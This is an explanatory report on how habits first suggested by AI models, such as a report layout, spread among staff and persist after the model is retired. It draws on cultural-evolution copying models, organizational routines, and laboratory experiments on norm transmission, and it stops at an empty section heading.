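# How behaviours that start with AI models spread and persist in human organizations

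## Copying, organizations and what it means to retire a model

People who work with AI models pick up phrases, rules for sorting cases, document layouts and ways of ordering the steps of a job. Some of these habits then spread among colleagues and reach people who never used the model. An AI-originated behaviour is any habit, wording, decision rule, norm or workflow that people first took from a model's output. Two older fields are relevant to how these behaviours spread and persist. Cultural evolution studies how the things people learn from one another change over time, and organization theory studies, among other things, how firms and hospitals keep doing things after the staff who began them have left.

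Suppose forty analysts in an office each write a weekly report. One of them asks a chatbot for help, and it suggests a layout with three lines of summary, then a table of risks, then a list of next steps. She likes the layout and keeps using it. Two colleagues see her report and copy the layout, the head of the team adopts it, and somebody saves a blank version to the shared drive. A year later the provider withdraws the chatbot and the office moves to a newer one, but most of the reports still open with three lines of summary.

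The layout could have outlasted the old chatbot for several reasons. The analysts may use it out of habit, or they may be filling in the blank version from the shared drive. The new chatbot may suggest the same layout, perhaps because its developers trained it on text that the old one wrote. Or the layout may be so obvious that the office would have arrived at it anyway. In this report, a model is retired when its provider withdraws it from use, whether or not the provider keeps its weights (the numbers that training produced). Residual influence is the difference a retired model still makes to behaviour, compared with what would have happened without it. To establish residual influence here, one has to know both that the layout is still in use and what the reports would look like if the old chatbot had never suggested it.

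### How people copy one another

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that they acquire from other people. Cultural transmission is the passing of that information from one person to another, by observation or teaching. Observation includes seeing what someone has made, so an analyst who copies the layout of a report in her inbox has learned it socially even if she has never met the report's writer. A trait is any behaviour or idea that one person can acquire from another, such as that layout.

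The simplest learner picks a colleague at random and does whatever that colleague does. If 70% of the office uses the layout, this learner adopts it with probability 0.7, so on average the share stays at 70%. Lasting change in one direction requires some departure from random copying. Researchers call these departures biases, without implying that they are mistakes.

Four copying biases matter here. Content bias is a tendency to adopt or remember a trait because of its own features, such as being simple or intuitive; a three-part layout is easier to remember than a nine-part one. Payoff bias is a tendency to copy people whose results are visibly better, such as an analyst whose reports never come back with questions. Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people of high standing regardless of the trait's merit, so colleagues copy the team head's layout. Conformist bias is a tendency to copy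 the majority more often than its share of the group would predict.

That last definition is narrower than everyday usage. Someone who adopts the common layout 70% of the time when 70% of her colleagues use it is copying at random, even though she looks like a conformist. A conformist in the technical sense would adopt that layout more than 70% of the time, and would adopt a layout that 30% of her colleagues use less than 30% of the time.

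Payoff bias and prestige bias are easy to confuse because successful people often have high standing. The textbook chapter *Chapter 5 Biased transmission*, from Acerbi, Mesoudi and Smolla's guide to simulating cultural evolution, distinguishes them by the cue the learner uses. A learner judges prestige by how much other people defer to someone, and success by something the learner could measure, such as wealth. An office can have plenty of visible deference but almost no visible information about who is successful.

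Real people differ widely in how far they conform, and the same person switches between following the majority, following payoffs and working things out alone, according to experiments reviewed in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space*. Some people conform only when unsure. In one experiment, participants who moved into a new group in a new environment conformed where they would otherwise have used trial and error, which matters for any workplace with new staff.

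### What machines change

An evolutionary process needs variation (different traits to choose among), transmission, and selection (some traits gaining adopters faster than others). Brinkmann and colleagues claim that intelligent machines now affect all three. Machines add variation when they produce traits no person had come up with, as the Go program AlphaGo did with some of its moves. They take part in transmission because a chatbot stores what people have written, as a book does, and also answers questions about it, as a teacher does. Ranking and recommendation software affects selection by influencing what people see and therefore what they can copy. People in turn select among machines when they choose one product over another and when they rate outputs during training, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

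The framework forms a loop because developers train later models on text that mixes human and machine writing. Brinkmann and colleagues call this seemingly inevitable. They also raise the possibility that a few large models come to dominate, which would reduce cultural diversity. In the office example, if most firms use the same two or three chatbots, the same layout can appear in a hundred offices that have had no contact with one another. An observer might mistake this for rapid copying between firms, when each firm got the layout from the same few chatbots.

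*Machine culture* argues for a perspective using chosen examples, and it labels its table of machine effects "tentative conjectures". It also lists as an open problem how much of a cultural change can be attributed to algorithms, since people have always used tools and nobody has a clean baseline without them. A more recent programme paper, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), still lists machine culture among directions for research. It mostly adds emphasis on how people choose among commercial and open models, the chosen models then talk to people at scale, and the preferences of each side feed back on the other. The framework therefore suggests where models might influence people, but estimating the size of that influence in any given workplace requires separate evidence.

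There is experimental evidence that language models pass on some kinds of content more readily than others. In a transmission chain, each participant learns from earlier ones and passes something on to later ones, so weak preferences accumulate over the steps. Researchers had long used such chains to study what kinds of content people retain. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, reports five preregistered experiments of this kind on the early model ChatGPT-3. The model favoured content that was consistent with gender stereotypes, negative, social, threat-related or biologically counterintuitive, as people had in the same tests.

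They infer that such content is common in the training data, and warn that models could magnify people's existing preference for appealing content over informative content. The result concerns stories and one old model, so it does not transfer directly to report layouts. But if a model tends to favour traits that people would favour anyway, as both this result and chains that converge on human biases suggest, then a trait's success after passing through a model is weak evidence that the model was needed for that success.

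### The arithmetic of copying

The biases have standard formulas that are simple enough to work by hand. Let p be the share of a large group that has the trait, so 1 − p is the share without it. Time runs in rounds, and in the office one round is one week's report.

For content bias, *Model 3*, from Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, has everyone meet one randomly chosen person per round. A person without the trait meets someone who has it with probability p, and then switches with some fixed probability, here written β. The people able to switch are 1 − p of the group. The share in the next round is therefore

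p + βp(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. With β = 0.1, a trait at 1% gains about 0.1 percentage points in a round, a trait at 50% gains 2.5 points, and a trait at 99% again gains about 0.1 points, so adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Payoff bias takes the same form when the trait reliably improves visible results. A negative β describes a trait that compares badly with the alternative, so its users gradually switch back.

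Conformist bias needs at least three people to copy from, because three is the smallest number that can contain a majority without unanimity. The version in *Model 5* of the same tutorial follows Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. Each learner looks at three random people. If all three have the trait she adopts it, and if none has it she does not. If two have it, she adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3 instead of the 2/3 that random copying would give. If only one has it, the probability is 1/3 − D/3. The number D runs from 0, which is random copying, to 1, where the learner always joins the majority of her sample. Weighting each case by how often it comes up gives

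p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3).

The terms without D add up to p, and what is left is

p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The factor 2p − 1 changes sign at one half, so conformity raises a share above that point and lowers a share below it. With D = 1, a share of 0.7 becomes 0.784 and a share of 0.3 becomes 0.216. The share stays constant only at 0, 0.5 and 1, and any small deviation from 0.5 grows. Conformity therefore hinders every new trait at first and protects every established one, whether the trait is good or bad.

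Prestige instead affects whom people copy. *Chapter 5 Biased transmission* models it by giving each person a weight and letting learners choose in proportion to the weights. Suppose a newcomer picks one of ten colleagues to copy. With equal weights, each has a 10% chance of being chosen. If one senior user has a weight of 5 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the senior user's chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%. The weights make the outcome depend on what a few people happen to do, without favouring any particular trait. In *Chapter 5 Biased transmission*, when there are few high-status people, the trait that most of them hold at the start usually takes over, though in some runs a trait won that only a quarter of them had held. The chatbot's layout therefore has a much better start if the head of the team tries it than if an intern does, regardless of how good the layout is.

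The remaining ingredient is adoption straight from the AI. In *Model 2* of Mesoudi's tutorial, people without a trait acquire it at a constant rate μ per round whatever anyone else is doing, which gives

p + μ(1 − p).

Mesoudi uses this form for traits that people independently reinvent because they are intuitive. It also suits a chatbot, because the chatbot makes its suggestion to a user whether or not the user's colleagues have adopted it. The curve is also different. It is r-shaped, with growth fastest at the beginning, when everyone is still available to adopt, and then slowing.

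Most adoption curves in a literature of more than 3,000 studies are S-shaped, including the classic case of hybrid corn in two Iowa farming communities. In *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Henrich (2001) showed that individual learning from the environment produces only r-curves, and that a mixture of individual learning and biased copying produces an S-curve only when copying predominates. Adoption does sometimes follow an r-curve, as it did when doctors who were isolated from their colleagues began prescribing tetracycline.

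The shape of an adoption curve is not enough to tell whether people learned an AI-originated behaviour from the machine (r-shaped) or from colleagues (S-shaped). *Model 3* cautions that many processes produce S-curves, some of them purely individual. For example, if a firm hands out chatbot licences slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, adoption would follow the same S-curve even if nobody copied a colleague.

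### A retirement worked through

The pieces can be put together to see what withdrawing a source does. What follows is an illustration built from the standard forms above, with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to an office. It has a precedent in Henrich's mixed model, which also adds individual uptake to biased copying. The share next week is

p + μ(1 − p) + p(1 − p)[β + D(2p − 1)].

Let β = −0.05, so that the new layout is mildly inferior. When one of its users compares it with a colleague's old layout, she has a one in twenty chance of switching back. Let D = 0.20, a modest conformist bias. Retiring the model sets μ to zero.

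With μ at zero, whether the layout spreads or declines depends on the sign of the term in square brackets, 0.4p − 0.25, which is negative below p = 0.625 and positive above it. A mildly inferior layout therefore survives the loss of its source only if more than 62.5% of the office already uses it. A bare majority is not enough, because conformity must also offset the layout's own disadvantage.

If no analysts use the layout at first and the chatbot is in use with μ = 0.03, then each week 3% of the analysts who lack the layout adopt it directly from the chatbot. The share of analysts using it rises, then levels off near 16%, where as many analysts give it up as take it up. If the provider then retires the chatbot, the layout dies out, with its share halving within four weeks and dropping below 1% after twelve.

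At μ = 0.05 the balance never occurs, and the layout eventually reaches everyone. Its share passes 30% after about 18 weeks, then grows by less than one percentage point a week for months, so anyone watching would think it had levelled off. It passes one half in week 42, the critical 62.5% in week 50 and 90% in week 64. If the provider withdraws the chatbot in week 45, when 55% of the analysts use the layout, the layout still declines and disappears. If the provider withdraws it in week 50 or later, the office still converges on the slightly worse layout, even though no chatbot is suggesting it.

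The critical value of μ between these two histories is about 0.039. The layout is a fad at 3% weekly uptake and a permanent change at 5%, a difference few firms could measure. In general, the survival threshold is (D − β)/2D and the critical uptake is (D − β)²/8D, so long as β lies between −D and D. If the layout were mildly better than the old one, with β = +0.05, the threshold would fall to 37.5% and the critical uptake to about 0.014. If the layout's disadvantage were at least D, no majority could keep it in use.

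In this example, conformity keeps the AI's suggestion rare while people are still comparing it with what they had, but makes it hard to displace once it is the norm. Without conformity (D = 0), an uptake of 0.03 carries the layout to 60% instead of 16%. But an inferior layout then declines from any share below 100% once the chatbot is gone.

The equation assumes a very large office in which every analyst is equally likely to see every other analyst's report. With only forty people, a run of chance adoptions can push a trait above the threshold or back below it. Departments that rarely read one another's work can also end up with different majority layouts.

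*Social learning rules and the effectiveness of behavioural policy* (Veltri and Acerbi, 2026) examines a related question by simulating more varied learners. It looks at why the same public intervention spreads in one population and dies out in another. At the start, 5% of 400 simulated people have a behaviour in the control group, compared with 25% in the treated group. After that nobody intervenes, and people copy according to one of four rules. The model includes no AI, but its design resembles a chatbot that a provider withdraws as soon as its first users have adopted its suggestion. The gap between the two groups at the end corresponds to residual influence.

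| Copying rule | Everyone follows the rule: final share from a 5% start / a 25% start | 70% follow it, the rest split among the other rules: final share from a 5% start / a 25% start |
|---|---|---|
| Conformist | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| Prestige | 6% / 23% | 90% / 93% |
| Payoff | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Random | 6% / 27% | 69% / 78% |

The mixed populations ran for longer in three of the four cases (1,500 steps for the conformist and prestige mixtures and 500 for the random one, against 150 elsewhere), so the two columns are not strictly comparable, but the first is still informative. Conformists erased the push entirely, because at 25% adoption their chance of taking up the behaviour was only about 8%. Random copiers kept most of it, because random copying favours neither direction, though single runs varied widely around the average.

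In the payoff row, everyone ends up with the behaviour, including the control group, so the push changed only how quickly it spread. A useful AI suggestion that people would soon have found elsewhere can therefore become universal and leave no residual influence.

Veltri and Acerbi found that these results depend on the model's settings. When adopting the behaviour brought no average advantage but payoffs were noisy, the control group ended at 32% and the treated group at 73%. When the behaviour made people worse off, it disappeared from both groups. Among conformists, most settings gave no effect, but a push that just carried the group over its threshold could account for nearly the whole final difference, 97.5 percentage points in one case. They call the model a proof of concept. It leaves out much of what makes up an office, including institutions and the network of who sees whom.

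### Routines and organizational memory

Offices, unlike crowds, have regular staff turnover. If some analysts leave each week and every replacement arrives using the old layout, the equation above implies that the chatbot's layout can survive without the chatbot as long as weekly turnover stays below about 1.4%, or roughly half the staff in a year. At a turnover of 20% a year, about 97% of the office keeps using a well-established layout. Copying alone can therefore carry a habit through ordinary staff changes up to a limit, and organizations have ways to sustain it beyond that limit.

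The central concept is the routine, a repeated pattern of work that an organization keeps even as its members change. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter based their 1982 theory of how firms evolve on routines, which play roughly the role in it that genes play in biology. Levitt and March (1988) reviewed the research that followed in *Organizational Learning*. They define routines broadly to include forms, rules, procedures, conventions, strategies and technologies, along with the beliefs that support or contradict them, and describe routines as "capable of surviving considerable turnover in individual actors". People match a procedure to a situation more often than they calculate which action would be best. For example, an analyst preparing a weekly report on a Friday afternoon uses the layout that weekly reports usually have.

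Routines pass to new members through training, imitation and socialization, and between organizations when staff change jobs or firms merge. People learn the routine without its history, and this is also true of routines that began with an AI. For example, if a chatbot proposes that reports include a table of risks, an analyst who joins two years later learns to include the table, but nobody tells her where the idea came from, and quite possibly nobody remembers. If the chatbot has since been withdrawn, she cannot reconsider the table on that ground, because she does not know that a chatbot proposed it. For the same reason, asking staff which of their habits came from an AI will miss the most thoroughly adopted ones.

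Behaviours that start with AI models can persist in an organization's memory, which is spread over files, procedures and people. Levitt and March describe organizational memory as often coherent and sometimes jumbled, often enduring and sometimes lost, so not every AI suggestion stays for good.

The competency trap can also keep a poor routine in place among people who are free to change it, because people get better at what they practise. Studies of aircraft production found that the labour cost of the nth airframe was close to the cost of the first multiplied by n to the power −a, where a is a constant that differs between products. If a is 0.3, for example, an analyst writing her fiftieth report in the chatbot's layout needs about 31% of the time the first one took. A rival layout that takes a fifth less time at the same level of practice would still take her more than two and a half times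 as long on the first attempt. If she tries it once, finds it slow and goes back, she never gets the practice that would make it faster than the old one. *Organizational Learning* gives the standard typewriter keyboard as a familiar example, and cites Lynne Zucker's 1977 experiments for the version of the trap that concerns new procedures.

Practice changes β. A layout that was slightly worse when the chatbot suggested it may be better for these analysts by the time the chatbot is gone, so the share it needs to survive falls. This is a reason to doubt the fixed β of −0.05 and to expect more persistence than the worked example shows. But the trap has limits. Levitt and March note that an existing routine is unlikely to last when the alternative is much better, and that people who learn a new procedure quickly are less likely to stay stuck in an old one.

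An organization that does well whatever it does can also be misled, because it credits the routines it happened to be using. This is called superstitious learning. An office that adopts a chatbot's layout in a year of easy growth will believe the layout helped. Payoff bias then favours the layout for an imagined advantage, which the formulas for β do not distinguish from a real one.

All of this comes from research that predates chatbots by decades, much of it on manufacturing. There is no obvious reason why a routine should work differently if a machine, rather than a person, started it. Machine suggestions may still differ in practice because they are easy to request again. An analyst who has forgotten a layout can get another in seconds, so remembering any particular one matters less.

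### Where a behaviour persists after retirement

A behaviour that starts with an AI model can persist in people's habits, written documents, successor models and other models still running. Withdrawing the original model does not directly change any of them.

Habits are the case the equation covers. Once the source is gone, whether the behaviour persists depends on how it compares with the alternatives, how strongly people conform, and how many already have it. People also take their habits with them when they leave, which removes a behaviour from one organization and may introduce it to another.

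A template, checklist or onboarding guide shows the layout to each new reader regardless of how many colleagues currently use it, so documents belong in the formula's μ alongside the chatbot. Someone who saves the chatbot's suggestion as a template adds a second component to μ, which the provider cannot switch off. A document can even restart a behaviour that everybody had dropped, when an analyst finds the file three years later and assumes it is the standard. The office itself can delete the file, provided that somebody knows it exists and where it came from.

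A successor model replaces a retired model and may have been trained partly on that model's outputs. Developers can use these outputs deliberately or collect them unknowingly with other text from the web. Either way, the old suggestion can return under a new product name. For example, the office's own reports could bring it back if they reach a training set.

Other models still running may make the same suggestion as the retired one because they learned from similar text. These include rival products, older versions that some customers keep, and downloaded copies of models whose developers published the weights. A provider can stop serving a model with published weights but cannot recall the copies.

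Total direct uptake is therefore the sum of contributions from the retired model, documents, the successor and other models, and retirement removes only the first. Suppose retirement lowers the total in the worked example from 0.05 to 0.03 instead of to zero. A layout will then spread to everyone if more than about 46% of the office already uses it, compared with 62.5% if uptake falls to zero. Below 46%, its use settles at 16% instead of dying out.

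A behaviour persists when people keep it up and pass it on after models have stopped suggesting it. Under continued exposure, people would drop the behaviour if no model kept suggesting it. The two cases look the same in a count of reports. In the worked model, the share using the layout can be stable only at zero or 100% when there is no source, so a steady 16% long after retirement would mean that something is still supplying the layout. A steady minority is less conclusive in real offices, because it could also come from one department at 100% and several at zero.

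Comparing people with different exposure to AI models gives better evidence. If newcomers with no access to a model or template still adopt the layout from their colleagues, people are transmitting it. If its use collapses in a team that loses all its AI tools but holds up in a team that only changed providers, exposure to models was sustaining it. Details peculiar to the retired model also help. Any chatbot could produce a table of risks, but an unusual column heading that only the retired model produced must have survived in a habit or a file.

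Continued exposure does not by itself rule out residual influence, because the source of the exposure matters. If the successor suggests the layout because its developers trained it on the retired model's outputs, the retired model still has influence through its replacement. If a rival suggests the layout because it and the retired model learned from the same business manuals, the layout would probably have reached the office anyway. The retired model's residual influence may then be close to zero, even if every analyst still uses the layout.

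## Laboratory norms that outlived the people who started them

A small, fixed point of light in a completely dark room appears to move because the viewer has nothing to judge its position against. Viewers typically see it drift by a few centimetres, and they cannot check whether they are right. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif used this illusion in the 1930s to study social influence. In one experiment, participants who were secretly working for him announced unrealistically large distances, and most of the real participants then gave similar ones. Sherif (1937) explained that vague stimuli are especially useful for getting positive results in experiments on suggestion. The illusion therefore shows influence at its strongest, and people who can check their answers at work should be harder to sway.

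Jacobs and Campbell (1961) added turnover to this set-up. They filled most of the places in a small group with planted participants, who called out exaggerated distances, and the real participants went along. After each round of estimates, the experimenters replaced one person with a newcomer, starting with the planted participants and then moving on to the real ones. Each replacement counts as one generation. Control groups judged the light with no planted participants present, to show what people would have said without being misled. The gap between the two sets of estimates measures the remaining influence of people who have left.

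Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) report in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* that significant traces of the inflated norm remained for about four or five generations after the last planted participant had left. Estimates then tended to return to the level of the control groups. The decline was gradual, according to Baum, Richerson and colleagues in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*.

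When a group of four replaces one member at a time, the first group with no planted participant still contains three people who heard one in person, and the last of them leaves three replacements later. A norm that fades after four or five generations has lasted only slightly longer than the people who learned it first-hand. If an office loses 20% of its staff a year, longest-serving first, replacing everyone takes five years. Converting laboratory generations into years on that basis would be risky, because people have far more chances to drift away from a habit, or to get good at it, in five years of daily work than in one session.

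### How quickly a norm fades

The speed of the decline depends on how much of the group's exaggeration each newcomer takes over. As an illustration with invented numbers, start with three planted participants and one real one. Suppose each newcomer adopts a fixed fraction f of the average exaggeration among the three people already there, and then sticks to it. Let eₙ be the exaggeration of the nth real participant, as a share of what the planted participants announced. Then

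eₙ = f(eₙ₋₁ + eₙ₋₂ + eₙ₋₃)/3,

where each planted participant has a value of 1. The table gives the average exaggeration left in the group once all the planted participants have gone.

| Fraction each newcomer takes over | First generation without them | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 27% |
| 95% | 92% | 83% | 73% |

Jacobs and Campbell's groups behaved most like the top row. The norm eventually dies out in every row, because less than 100% of it survives each step. But an experimenter who stopped after five generations could easily mistake the bottom row for a permanent change.

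Mesoudi and Whiten describe the original result as a degree of conformist transmission. But a newcomer who averages what she sees with what she hears would produce the same pattern, so the result does not establish conformist bias in the narrow sense. Strong conformity should have preserved the norm, since most of the group held it at the start.

Every newcomer watches the light for herself, and what she sees keeps pulling the estimate back towards a few centimetres. In the office example from the previous section, the equivalent would be a second chatbot that always recommends the old layout and that nobody ever retires. Jacobs and Campbell argued more broadly that social influence alone cannot sustain an arbitrary tradition against such a pull, so any belief that persists, even a superstition, must have some value of its own.

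### Easy strategies and profitable ones

Weick and Gilfillan (1971) studied traditions that did not conflict with what participants could see. They taught groups either an easy or a hard strategy for the same task, and both worked equally well. As new members replaced old ones, the groups taught the easy strategy kept it for several generations, while those taught the hard one soon abandoned it.

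This points to content bias. Both strategies came from the experimenters, and each began as the practice of a whole group, so differences in prestige or majority size cannot easily explain the result. The strategies also worked equally well when people carried them out properly. But newcomers may have carried out the hard one badly, which would have hurt the group's results and could have led people to abandon it through payoff bias. Some newcomers may also have failed to learn it, rather than preferred the alternative.

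All of these explanations imply that simple habits are more likely to persist when the behaviour starts with an AI model. A three-line summary should survive staff turnover better than a nine-step rule for grading risks, even if analysts find both equally useful. But a chatbot can make a hard procedure easy by carrying out the steps itself. Analysts may then follow the nine-step rule for years without learning it and drop it as soon as they have to apply it by hand.

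Baum and colleagues extended Jacobs and Campbell's method to a task with real payoffs, without planting confederates. Groups of four students repeatedly had to agree whether to solve an anagram on a red card or a blue one. A red anagram earned each member 10 cents. A blue one earned each member 25 cents but brought a time-out of one, two or three minutes, fixed for the whole session. An anagram took about a minute, so red paid roughly 10 cents a minute, while blue paid about 12.5, 8.3 or 6.3 cents depending on the time-out. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, and sessions ran for 10 to 15 generations.

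When the time-out lasted three minutes, which gave red its biggest advantage, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With two minutes, groups still favoured red overall, but two later swung heavily towards blue. With one minute, they leaned weakly towards blue and fluctuated a great deal. Members explained the choice to newcomers, sometimes with wrong explanations that the researchers coded as "mythology", so a group could pass on a profitable choice without understanding why it was profitable.

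It is harder to say how much the groups owed to tradition. Mesoudi and Whiten point out that this study and others like it had no control condition in which one person worked alone for the same length of time. Without one, researchers cannot rule out that the students would have found the better card just as quickly by themselves. Researchers now use several such controls, and *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) compares two of them, extended and repeated individual learning.

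The stability of a convention also depends on what newcomers receive from their predecessors. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 2003 experiment by Schotter and Sopher in which successive pairs played a game with two options. The players earned something only if they chose the same option, but each option favoured a different player. When earlier pairs passed on verbal advice, conventions stayed stable for long periods, separated by short bursts of change. When new pairs saw only a record of earlier choices and payoffs, play kept fluctuating. By analogy, leaving new analysts a note to use the chatbot's layout should preserve it better than leaving them a folder of old reports that use it.

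### The same estimate from a named office

In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker reused Jacobs and Campbell's task but varied the standing of the person who gave the inflated estimate. Participants heard it from another individual, from a fellow member of an organization, or from the holder of a named office in that organization. The light and the judgement she wanted them to adopt were the same in each case.

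Zucker examined whether people passed the judgement on to newcomers, maintained it over time and resisted attempts to change it. All three increased with official standing, from weakest when the estimate came from an individual to strongest when it came from an office-holder. Mesoudi and Whiten likewise report that instructions stressing membership of an organization made transmission significantly more faithful. In terms of the table above, official standing raises the fraction that each newcomer adopts.

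Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, explain the result with two concepts. Objectification means that people come to understand an action in a way that no longer depends on who performs it. Exteriority means that they experience it as an external fact about the world. An official position helps with both, because its duties stay the same when somebody else takes it over. As both increase, a practice becomes more institutionalized, meaning that people take it for granted as effective and necessary.

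A theorist can argue in a circle by calling a practice institutionalized because it lasts and then saying that it lasts because it is institutionalized. Zucker (1987) criticizes earlier theories for this in *Institutional Theories of Organization*. Her experiment avoids the problem because she set the speaker's standing before she measured persistence.

It is less clear why standing had this effect. Her 1987 review lists competing interpretations of her measures, including differences in information, sanctions and the power of organizations. For example, participants may have assumed that the office-holder knew more about the light. Mesoudi and Whiten suggest instead that conformity is especially effective within an explicit group, perhaps because people evolved to be loyal to their own group.

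These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a chatbot is retired. Suppose a provider withdraws a chatbot and announces that it made too many errors. If the analysts follow the official layout because they thought the chatbot knew best, the announcement should weaken the habit. If they follow it because that is what they think a report looks like, the announcement should make little difference. If they follow it only because a manager sends back reports in any other format, the habit should last as long as the manager keeps checking. Zucker treats sanctions as a sign of weak institutionalization, since an organization needs them only when people have attractive alternatives.

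### Official procedures and colleagues' tips

The experiment suggests that an AI output will last longer if an organization adopts it as official procedure than if a colleague passes it on as a tip. For example, a chatbot might propose the same table of risks to two teams. In one, an analyst mentions at lunch that the table is handy. In the other, the head of reporting puts it in the manual as the standard format. The second team's newcomers should be more likely to learn the table, keep using it without reminders and stick with it when a successor model suggests something else.

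Applying Zucker's findings to a manual goes beyond what she tested, because she varied the standing of a speaker and a manual has no speaker. Her account of objectification supports doing so, since a written standard depends even less on any one person than an office does. But a firm can also give the chatbot itself official standing as its "approved assistant", a position that passes to a new model when the old one is replaced. If the new model recommends a different format, the staff's deference to the approved assistant may help displace the old layout.

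Official standing also comes in degrees. Tolbert and Zucker describe three stages. In the first, an organization adopts an arrangement to solve a problem of its own, and the arrangement sometimes lasts only as long as the person in charge of it. In the second, managers in many organizations come to agree that the arrangement is valuable and adopt it partly for that reason. Tolbert and Zucker place quality circles and employee assistance programmes at this stage, and note that most such arrangements have a fad-like quality. The third stage, full institutionalization, requires nearly all the likely adopters to take up the practice and several generations of members to keep it going.

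A practice can stall if the people it harms organize against it, or if nobody can show that it works while promoters are offering something newer. The second danger seems particularly relevant to AI, where a newer model with its own recommended way of working is usually soon to follow. A procedure that started with an AI model could therefore become official and still disappear within a few years.

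A procedure can also stay official after people stop following it. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that an organization's formal structure may have very little to do with its daily work, because it also serves to make the organization look rational and modern to outsiders. The manual could still require the chatbot's table of risks while analysts leave it blank. Tolbert and Zucker object that a structure with no effect on action is not really institutionalized, and say research had not established how often formal structure and daily work differ. Either way, a study of persistence should check the reports as well as the manual.

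The reasons people give for a practice are another clue to how entrenched it is. Zucker cites American civil service reform, which its supporters first justified as a cure for corruption and the power of party bosses. Later they described it as something any modern, efficient city government required. Similarly, analysts in an office might once have said that the table of risks prevents surprises, but now say only that reports have one. By then the practice is probably hard to remove, whether or not it still prevents surprises.

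### From the dark room to the workplace

Zucker built on Jacobs and Campbell's procedure, so the basic finding that people pass on an inflated estimate does not depend on a single experiment. *Primer for Experimental Methods in Organization Theory*, which Zucker co-wrote with Levine, Schilke and others, defends laboratory experiments as the best way to isolate a cause, but says that only replication across different populations and settings can show how far a result generalizes. It adds that field data have the same problem, citing a project in which only about half of the findings from archival data held up in other periods and places. The dark-room experiments are good evidence that official standing can make a norm last longer, but they can't be used to estimate how much longer a firm's official template will last.

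The norm's arbitrariness could bias the comparison in either direction. Participants were easy to influence because they couldn't check their answers, but what they saw kept drawing their answers away from the norm. A report layout usually faces no such pull, so it might last longer. Feedback also matters. In a later experiment with towers, groups kept more closely to their own designs, and improved them less, when their towers were measured five minutes after completion, following a stability test. Participants found it harder to judge whether a new idea would work, so they relied more on what others had done. Offices often wait months to learn whether a way of working is effective, which should help arbitrary habits survive.

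The short sessions gave participants little time to practice an inferior method until it felt faster, or to organize against a norm. The small groups exaggerated the effect of each departure, since one person is a quarter of a group of four but a fortieth of an office of forty. Unlike a firm, the groups were also not divided into departments.

The biggest difference is that the source disappeared more completely in the laboratory. After Jacobs and Campbell's planted participants left the room, the norm remained only in what the others remembered and said aloud. Newcomers had no written record of the inflated distances, and no replacement arrived already trained to repeat them. A retired chatbot can leave behind both a written record, in templates, and trained replacements, in successor models. To run an equivalent experiment in an office, somebody would have to delete the templates and keep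 the staff away from any model that suggests the layout. Otherwise a fifth generation of analysts might still be using the layout without having learned it from the fourth.

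## Experiments in which people copied a machine and then each other

In the dark-room experiments, people secretly working for the experimenter introduced the norm. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin have twice used a machine in that role, partly because Go players seemed to have changed their game after AlphaGo. Both times, some participants watched a machine solve a puzzle, and later participants learned only from other people. In the experiment published in 2022, the machine's influence had vanished by the third generation of people after it. In the one published in 2026, most groups were still using the machine's strategy when the experiment ended.

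Both experiments included comparison groups that had no contact with a machine, so the researchers could directly measure how much of the machine's influence remained. This is rarely possible in a workplace.

### A habit of avoiding large losses

Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, gave 177 people a planning puzzle. The screen showed six nodes, each with two arrows leading to other nodes. Each arrow followed added 140 or 20 points, or subtracted 20 or 100. Players had 15 seconds to enter the highest-scoring eight-move route they could find. They could see the whole network, so the difficulty lay in looking ahead.

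Earlier research on this kind of puzzle had found that people tend to stop considering a route once it includes a large loss, even if later gains would more than cover it. Psychologists call this aversive pruning, because the planner cuts a branch off the tree of possible routes. In the standard model, a player values a move at

R + (1 − γ)V,

where R is the points it brings at once, V is the value of the best continuation, and γ is the share of the future that the player ignores. In a pilot study, γ was about 0.45 after a loss of 100 points and 0.20 after any other move.

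For example, suppose one move loses 100 points but leads to later moves worth 300, while another gains 20 points and leads to later moves worth 120. The first move is better by 60 points overall. But a typical participant values it at −100 + 0.55 × 300 = 65, values the second at 20 + 0.80 × 120 = 116, and chooses wrongly. The researchers gave their algorithm the opposite tendency, with γ at 0.05 after a large loss and 0.5 otherwise. It would value the two moves at 185 and 80 and choose correctly. They also tuned it to score about as well as people did in the pilot, so it differed from them in bias rather than overall skill.

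The experiment used 800 networks. Aversive pruning lowers the expected score in half of them and raises it in the other half. Each network had two chains of eight players, making 1,600 chains in total. The algorithm was the second player in one of each network's two chains, and all the other players were people. Each person watched an animation of the previous player's route through the same network, saw its score, and then entered their own route. Nobody knew whether a route came from a person or the algorithm.

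In the networks where pruning hurts, the people directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than they otherwise would have. Ordinary copying between people added only about 4 points per generation, so seeing the algorithm's route once helped about as much as eight generations of copying. In the next generation the advantage was about 13 points, which was not statistically significant, and after that there was no detectable effect. The researchers had predicted a lasting gain when they preregistered the study.

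Participants copied high-scoring routes more closely. But when scores were equal, they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's routes than from other people's routes. The origin of each route was hidden, so distrust of machines cannot explain the difference. Content bias is a better explanation, because the algorithm accepted large losses, and participants in the human-only chains also copied somewhat less from routes that contained such losses. Both comparisons were exploratory, and the effect in the human-only chains was small.

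### Three machines and a choice of whom to copy

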